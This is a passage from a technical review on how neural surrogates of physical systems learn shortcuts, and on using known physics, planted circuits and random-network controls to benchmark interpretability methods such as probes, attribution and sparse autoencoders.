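| New combinations of familiar levels | 0.282 | 2.57 |
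| Complexity outside the training range | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| Time step outside the training range | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| Both outside the training range | 0.419 | 4.75 |

The ratios make the decline look worse than it typically was. Suppose the error on one equation rises from 0.01 to 0.08, while on another it stays at 0.5. The average ratio is 4.5, but the average error rises by only 14%. The median ratio for new time steps was 1.9. Still, the errors did grow, even when the complexity and the time step were each familiar and only their combination was new.

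One possible reason is that complex fields always came with large time steps in the training data, so a network could judge how far to advance the flow from how complicated it looked. A similar link had made the PINN feature that tracked only time seem to follow a travelling wave. Chu and colleagues did not test whether their models used this shortcut. The models usually had enough information to work out the time step from the changes between the five frames they received before making a prediction.

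More complex training data reduced the average error slightly but increased the ratios. Pretraining on other simulations did not reliably help either. In 15 of 40 combinations of design and equation, the pretrained model did worse than one of the same size trained from scratch.

Accuracy on the first frame also had almost no correlation (0.04) with how much the error grew over ten frames. MORPH, one of the five designs, predicted the first frame well on several equations, but its average error over ten frames was typically nine times its first-frame error. For Poseidon, another design, the factor was two.

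### Why random splits let shortcuts through

The usual test of a network uses a random part of the data set aside from training. This detects a network that has only memorised its examples, as long as the test examples differ enough from them. It can't detect a shortcut that works throughout the dataset, because the test data contains the same pattern as the training data. The rainfall–runoff networks that confused temperature with sunlight passed tests on past weather for this reason.

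Dividing the frames of a single simulation between training and test sets makes the test even easier. If a tester randomly sets aside 20% of the frames, the network will have trained on the frame just before or after 96% of the test frames, and may only need to interpolate.

Some evidence suggests that flow surrogates do learn in this local way. In *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a training step on one flow reduces the error on another, using the influence measure from their work on symmetries. The equations are the same at all times, so if a network had learned them, training at one time should reduce its error at every other time. Instead, the influence faded quickly as the time difference grew, and it was almost absent between families of starting conditions. Both a convolutional network and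 a transformer behaved this way despite low test errors.

Low influence does not prove memorisation. A network that has already learned the common rule may have only small, unrelated errors left, so correcting one would not help with the others. This explanation is less likely because Amarel and colleagues found the same pattern throughout training. A more direct test would leave whole time ranges or families of starting conditions out of training and measure the error on them.

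Holding out whole groups is better than a random split, but the tester has to choose groups in which the suspected shortcut fails. Testing whether a model infers the time step from the complexity of the field requires complex fields with small steps. For the aortas, holding out whole patients was not enough because it did not vary the inflow through a given vessel. Varying it would require several simulations of the same aorta with different inflows, including a reversed one.

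The table lists the failures with the test that missed each one and the test that revealed it.

| Surrogate | Test it passed | What it had learned instead | Test that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood flow from the shape of an aorta | mass conservation | part of the direction, with some of the flow reversed | signed angle between predicted and true velocity |
| Droplets in a mixture | moderate field error, exact mass conservation | a critical size in the wrong place | which droplets survive |
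| Noisy phase separation | growth of the separated regions | a wrong mobility offset by a wrong driving force | comparison with the known mobility |
| PINN for a fast wave | residual at the training points | zero almost everywhere | residual at fresh points |
| PINN with two separate outputs | residual at fresh points | outputs that do not belong together | the relation between the outputs |
| PINN with a wrong coefficient | residual | the solution of a different equation | residual for a range of coefficients |
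| PINN with a term favouring four vortices | all checks on a single run | vortices that came from the extra term | training without the driving force |
| Fourier neural operator | error on the training grid | a rule tied to that grid | energy spectrum on other grids |
| Physics foundation models | error under the training conditions | rules tied to those conditions, not yet identified | new combinations and new time steps |

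## Known physics as a benchmark for interpretability methods

Researchers developed probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions largely to study networks such as language models, where nobody knows the correct description of what happens inside. A surrogate seems a good place to test these methods first, because researchers know the physics it was trained on.

Without a benchmark, scientists usually judge an explanation of a neural network by whether it looks reasonable. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, object that a reasonable explanation may not describe how the network makes its predictions, and that experts can disagree about what is reasonable.

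Physics has three advantages as a benchmark for interpretability methods. A tester can calculate the true quantities to many digits, such as the plastic strain in a simulated bar, which isn't possible for a property of language like sarcasm. A solver can also generate as much data as the test needs, including rare cases. And the tester can change one condition, such as the stiffness of a spring, while keeping everything else the same.

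### Knowing the law but not the algorithm

The main objection to this benchmark is that a physical law fixes the right answers but not the steps a network takes to reach them. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives a simple example. A network receives x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4, and has to predict y₂ under the rule y = w·x. It can compute w = 6/2 = 3 and then 3 × 4 = 12, or it can compute x₂/x₁ = 2 and then 2 × 6 = 12, without ever computing w.

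If a probe doesn't find w, either the probe missed it or the network used the second route. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 small transformers on longer series of this kind, then edited their hidden states to make each behave as if w were 0.5. The edit worked in 4 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. Since nobody knows how many of the 16 use w, these failures can't be used to calculate the method's error rate.

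The same problem arises with larger surrogates. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), who read gravitational force from a frozen orbit network in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, also probed four surrogates of a red supergiant for the star's total internal energy. A Fourier neural operator predicted the star's next state better than a standard convolutional network, with an error of 0.05 versus 0.09. But the probe's energy estimate was off by 95% on the operator and by 26% on the convolutional network.

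The operator's output includes the pressure, which largely determines the energy, so the information must be present by the last layer. The probe reads each grid cell separately, and the operator may store the fields in a form it can't use. Internò and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probe's error from the network's prediction error and how strongly the quantity curves as a function of the state. The curvature is the same for all four surrogates, so unless the limit's unknown constants differ between networks, it gives no reason to expect a worse result on the more accurate one.

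### Three ways to predict a spring

Kantamneni and colleagues then turned to a weight on a frictionless spring, whose position x obeys

d²x/dt² + ω₀²·x = 0

where ω₀ sets how fast it oscillates. With the velocity v, the equation becomes

d/dt (x, v) = A·(x, v),  A = [0, 1; −ω₀², 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 numbers per hidden state, to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones. The frequency ω₀ and the time step Δt varied between series, so a network had to infer their effect from the data.

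A physicist would use a formula with sines and cosines. Kantamneni and colleagues thought the network was more likely to use a numerical method, and they considered three. Each would require the network to compute an intermediate matrix that identifies the method. The table shows an example with ω₀ = 1, Δt = 0.5 and a starting state of x = 1 and v = 0.

| Method | How it predicts | Telltale matrix | Next x and v |
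|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep, here with two steps | extrapolates from rates of change at several past times | AΔt = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0] | 0.880, −0.531 |
| Taylor expansion, here to third order | adds up higher and higher rates of change at the current time | (AΔt)³ = [0, −0.125; 0.125, 0] | 0.875, −0.479 |
| Matrix exponential | multiplies the current state by the exact one-step matrix | e^(AΔt) = [0.878, 0.479; −0.479, 0.878] | 0.878, −0.479 |

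They ran four tests for each matrix. First, they used a linear probe to recover the matrix from the hidden states. Second, they compared the 25 networks to see whether those that encoded the matrix better also predicted better. Third, they used a reverse probe to predict the hidden states from the matrix and measured how much of the hidden states' variation the matrix explained. Finally, they replaced a hidden state with the reverse probe's reconstruction and checked whether the network could still predict the motion.

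| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of hidden variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing after the replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

In another experiment, they built the replacement for a different time step, and the predictions changed accordingly. This worked best with the matrix exponential, and they concluded that the transformers probably use it.

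### Why traces of all three complicate the verdict

A tester who looked only for the Taylor expansion would have found a probe score of 0.67, a strong link with accuracy and successful replacements in 11 of 25 networks, and could easily have mistaken these results for a discovery.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the traces of the other two methods are by-products, because

e^(AΔt) = I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …

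where I is the matrix that leaves a state unchanged. To check this, they made artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. The probe and reverse-probe scores for the other two methods came out close to those from the real networks. This supports their explanation, but the same two numbers, ω₀ and Δt, determine all three matrices, so a network that encodes any one of them will usually show traces of the others. The scores show which matrix the hidden states resemble most, and that matrix need not be the one the network computes with.

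The verdict also depends on the list of candidates. For a frictionless spring, another exact rule is

x(n+1) = 2·cos(ω₀Δt)·x(n) − x(n−1)

which needs only the last two positions. The cosine also appears twice in the matrix exponential, so a network that used this rule would leave traces of the exponential. Scoring each entry of the matrix separately would help, since the rule doesn't need the sine entries.

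The comparison also favoured the exponential because some time steps were nearly as long as a full oscillation. For ω₀Δt = 5, the third-order Taylor expansion moves a weight from x = 1 to −11.5, while the correct position is 0.284. A network using this expansion could not have predicted such series accurately.

For springs with friction, Kantamneni and colleagues used much shorter steps, for which all three methods are reasonably accurate, and the exponential lost most of its lead. Its best probe score was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for the multistep method, and all three matrices together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the hidden states. The transformers may have used a method other than these three. Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest that predicting a spring coming to rest requires less precision, and that the matrices are harder to encode because more of their entries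 vary. Knowing the equation doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

Later studies added controls. For example, Patil and colleagues used null networks and made predictions in advance, and Internò and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned networks.

### Attribution with a known answer

Attribution methods divide a single prediction among the inputs, for example to show which parts of the ocean made a network forecast a wet winter. To obtain a correct answer for comparison, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, made up a climate in which every place contributes separately:

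y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Here x₁ to x₄₅₈ are sea-surface temperatures relative to normal in 458 grid cells, and each C is a bent line through zero. Cell i's true contribution to y, compared with a normal ocean, is therefore C_i(x_i). They generated a million temperature maps and trained a network that explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in y on new maps.

They then compared each method's map of contributions with the true one. The average correlation was close to zero for the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. That was expected, because an input with a steep slope can still contribute little. If one cell adds 2x with x = 0.1 and another adds 0.5x with x = 3, the first has the steeper slope but contributes 0.2, while the second contributes 1.5. Four other methods reached about 0.8. One of them was occlusion, which sets one input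 to zero and records how much the prediction changes.

The missing 0.2 must come from the difference between the network and the formula. Occlusion applied to the true formula gives C_i(x_i) exactly, because all the other terms cancel, so its correlation would be 1. The inputs are correlated because neighbouring parts of the ocean warm and cool together. In the extreme case where x₁ = x₂, the rules y = 2x₁ and y = x₁ + x₂ give identical predictions but different contributions. Mamalakis and colleagues consider the comparison fair only if the network learns the formula almost perfectly. With correlated inputs, even 99% isn't close enough to tell a very good method from a perfect one.

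The benchmark is good at exposing large faults. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a prediction backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs. One of its rules gave positive contributions to Atlantic cells whose true contributions were negative, because the rule gives every input the same sign as the prediction. The 2022 benchmark, in which a network decides whether circles or squares cover more of an image, also exposed methods that can't tell positive contributions from negative ones.

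Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a dynamical system instead of a sum of separate terms. Their network forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a simplified convecting fluid whose state circles in one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. They used the equations to calculate three references for how each variable affects the forecast, each following the definition used by one family of methods. Correlations in magnitude were between 0.86 and 0.99, with one exception, when a method was compared with its own family's reference, but only between 0.19 and 0.33 when the reference was mismatched. A tester who chooses the wrong reference would therefore reject a method that works.

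The network's explanations agreed least with the equations inside the lobes, although its forecasts were better there than between them. For the gradient method, this disagreement reflects the network itself, because the gradient is by definition the network's slope. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the network learned the dynamics better in the unstable region between the lobes. They may be right, but their error measure is relative, so an error of 0.1 in a slope counts for less where the true slopes are large, as they probably are in the unstable region.

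### Transformers with a known circuit

Other researchers avoid the objection by choosing the algorithm first. Tracr, a program released by David Lindner and colleagues in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which parts carry out the task (the circuit). But most of the weights are zero, which makes the transformer look very different from a trained network, and an interpretability method could succeed because of that difference.

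In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 transformers to contain a chosen circuit. For example, a circuit might implement a program that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. The program first marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks, so "xaa" gives 1/3 and "xxa" gives 2/3. During training, they copied the activations of the part assigned to the first step from a run on "xxa" into a run on "xaa", and trained the network to answer 2/3, as the program would after the same swap. They also swapped the activations of parts with no assigned role and penalised any change in the answer. Without that penalty, unassigned parts took over some of the calculation.

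In a comparison of circuit-search methods on 16 of these transformers, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns which parts of the model to keep. Earlier comparisons, based partly on circuits found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two.

The benchmark may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their transformers were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right answer. Small gradients put methods that rely on them at a disadvantage. Training by swaps may also favour ACDC, which itself uses interventions, although one gradient-based method did about as well. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the circuit also affected the output, so the circuits may not be perfectly clean.

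A successor by Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tests explanations of circuits instead of searches for them. The team labelled each of 163 parts of 84 InterpBench circuits with one of five roles and a short description, then asked AI agents to work out the roles by experiment. The best agent chose the right role for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always answering with the most common role. The agents' written descriptions scored lower, at most 0.59 out of 1. The team left out a famous circuit because an agent might remember the published answer.

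Planted circuits would also suit surrogates. Gupta and colleagues' training method could make one group of oscillator networks use the matrix exponential, another a Taylor expansion and another the cosine rule. Researchers could then score Kantamneni and colleagues' four tests by how often each identifies the planted method.

### High scores from random transformers

A planted circuit tests whether a method finds what is there. Avoiding false positives is just as important, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on language models for them in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, published at ICLR 2026).

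The autoencoders produce too many features for people to examine, so researchers automate the work. One language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes an explanation, such as "names of months". A language model then receives the explanation and texts with marked words, and predicts whether the marks show where the feature is active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but random versions scored lower than trained ones in the smaller models. As a check on the scoring, they replaced every word's input with fresh random noise, and the scores fell close to chance.

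A random network can score well because it preserves information about its input. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain, but producing it takes no training. Heap and colleagues measured how closely features were tied to single words by computing the entropy of each feature's activity over different words. The entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one word and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, as features became less word-specific, but stayed low in the random versions.

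Heap and colleagues found that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found meaningful features in trained models, though they stress that autoencoders may still do so. The random weather model that followed the seasons had the same weakness.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Three popular types accounted for 67% to 73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the true directions.

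### A benchmark that counts misses and false alarms

A useful benchmark for surrogates would combine these ideas. For example, it could test whether a network that predicts stress in a metal bar uses accumulated plastic strain, a measure of hardening that the current strain and stress don't determine.

The benchmark needs positive controls, which are networks known to use the accumulated plastic strain. Building a law into the output doesn't guarantee that a network uses the strain, so the designer can instead use swap training to make chosen hidden units carry it to the later layers. Some of these networks should store the strain in a nonlinear form, such as its exponential, because real surrogates may do the same.

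Untrained networks can serve as negative controls, but they are easy to recognise. Networks deliberately trained to use a shortcut are a harder test. If every bar in the training data bends back and forth at the same rate, accumulated plastic strain grows in step with time. The benchmark designer can then train networks to predict hardening from a step counter rather than from plastic strain. On ordinary test data, a probe will recover plastic strain from the counter, and editing the counter will change the predicted stress by about the right amount. Test histories with pauses of random length distinguish the counter from plastic strain, because time passes during a pause but the strain doesn't accumulate.

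Before seeing results, the tester writes down which layer to examine, what score counts as a detection, and how much the stress should change after an edit. Someone else keeps the list of which network belongs to which group.

The table gives invented results for ten networks of each kind. It shows how many networks each method reported as using accumulated plastic strain.

| Networks | Uses the quantity? | Probe with R² above 0.8 | Probe above null networks | Edit, tested with pauses |
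|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, stored directly | yes | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Planted, stored as an exponential | yes | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Untrained | no | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted step counter | no | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| **Misses** | | **30%** | **40%** | **35%** |
| **False alarms** | | **70%** | **40%** | **5%** |

The simple probe misses the fewest networks that use the quantity, but it is useless here because it gives a positive result equally often for networks that don't. Comparison with null networks removes the false positives on untrained networks but hardly any on the step counters. The edits miss slightly more networks than the simple probe but rarely give a false positive.

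Known error rates also make a negative finding easier to interpret, but how convincing any result is still depends on how common the quantity is thought to be. If the edits have the error rates in the table and half of all real surrogates use accumulated plastic strain, a negative result is wrong 27% of the time and a positive one 7%. If only one surrogate in ten uses it, a negative result is wrong 4% of the time and a positive one 41%.

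Ten networks per group are too few to estimate the rates precisely. With one false alarm among 20 networks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 25%. The rates also apply only to networks that resemble the controls. If real surrogates store the quantity differently from the controls where it was planted, the method may miss it more often.

### From surrogates to language models

Gupta and colleagues regard their small transformers as a worst-case test. They argue that a method that can't find the circuit there won't give faithful results on a large language model. The argument is reasonable when a probe detects a quantity that an untrained network can't be using. It is less convincing when a method fails because of a peculiarity of small networks. Gupta and colleagues themselves left out sparse autoencoders because their transformers had too few features for a meaningful result.

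A method's success on a surrogate predicts its performance on a language model less reliably than its failure does. With a surrogate, the tester knows which quantity to look for and can calculate its value, but a language model may have many thousands of features and no agreed list of them. A false-alarm rate of 5% is acceptable when testing for one quantity, but across 16,384 features it would produce about 800 false discoveries.

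The right null score also depends on the data. An untrained surrogate scores well on smooth fields, whereas a random language model's activations mostly encode the input word. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A threshold set on spring or flow data therefore can't be reused for text, but the comparison with a random network can.

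Artificial data with many features could help bridge the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores an autoencoder by pairing its directions with the true ones and averaging the cosines between them. One version of the benchmark has 16,384 known features, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to test whether popular quality scores rise when an autoencoder finds more of the true features, which requires knowing what those features are. But the benchmark builds its activations as sums of directions. If language models store some information differently, an autoencoder could do well on the benchmark and still miss that information.

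On natural language models, testers can only compare a method's results with earlier findings. Khan and colleagues tried their agents on a published circuit that adds three numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B. One agent explained eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly, and another explained six. The reference was other researchers' analysis of the same model, so a disagreement could mean an error in either the agent's explanation or that analysis.

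One way to test whether physics benchmarks are useful for language models is to rank the same interpretability methods on surrogates, on transformers with planted circuits and on artificial features. If the rankings agree, a method's score on surrogates is some evidence of its value elsewhere. Otherwise, researchers should use the surrogate results only to choose methods for surrogates.
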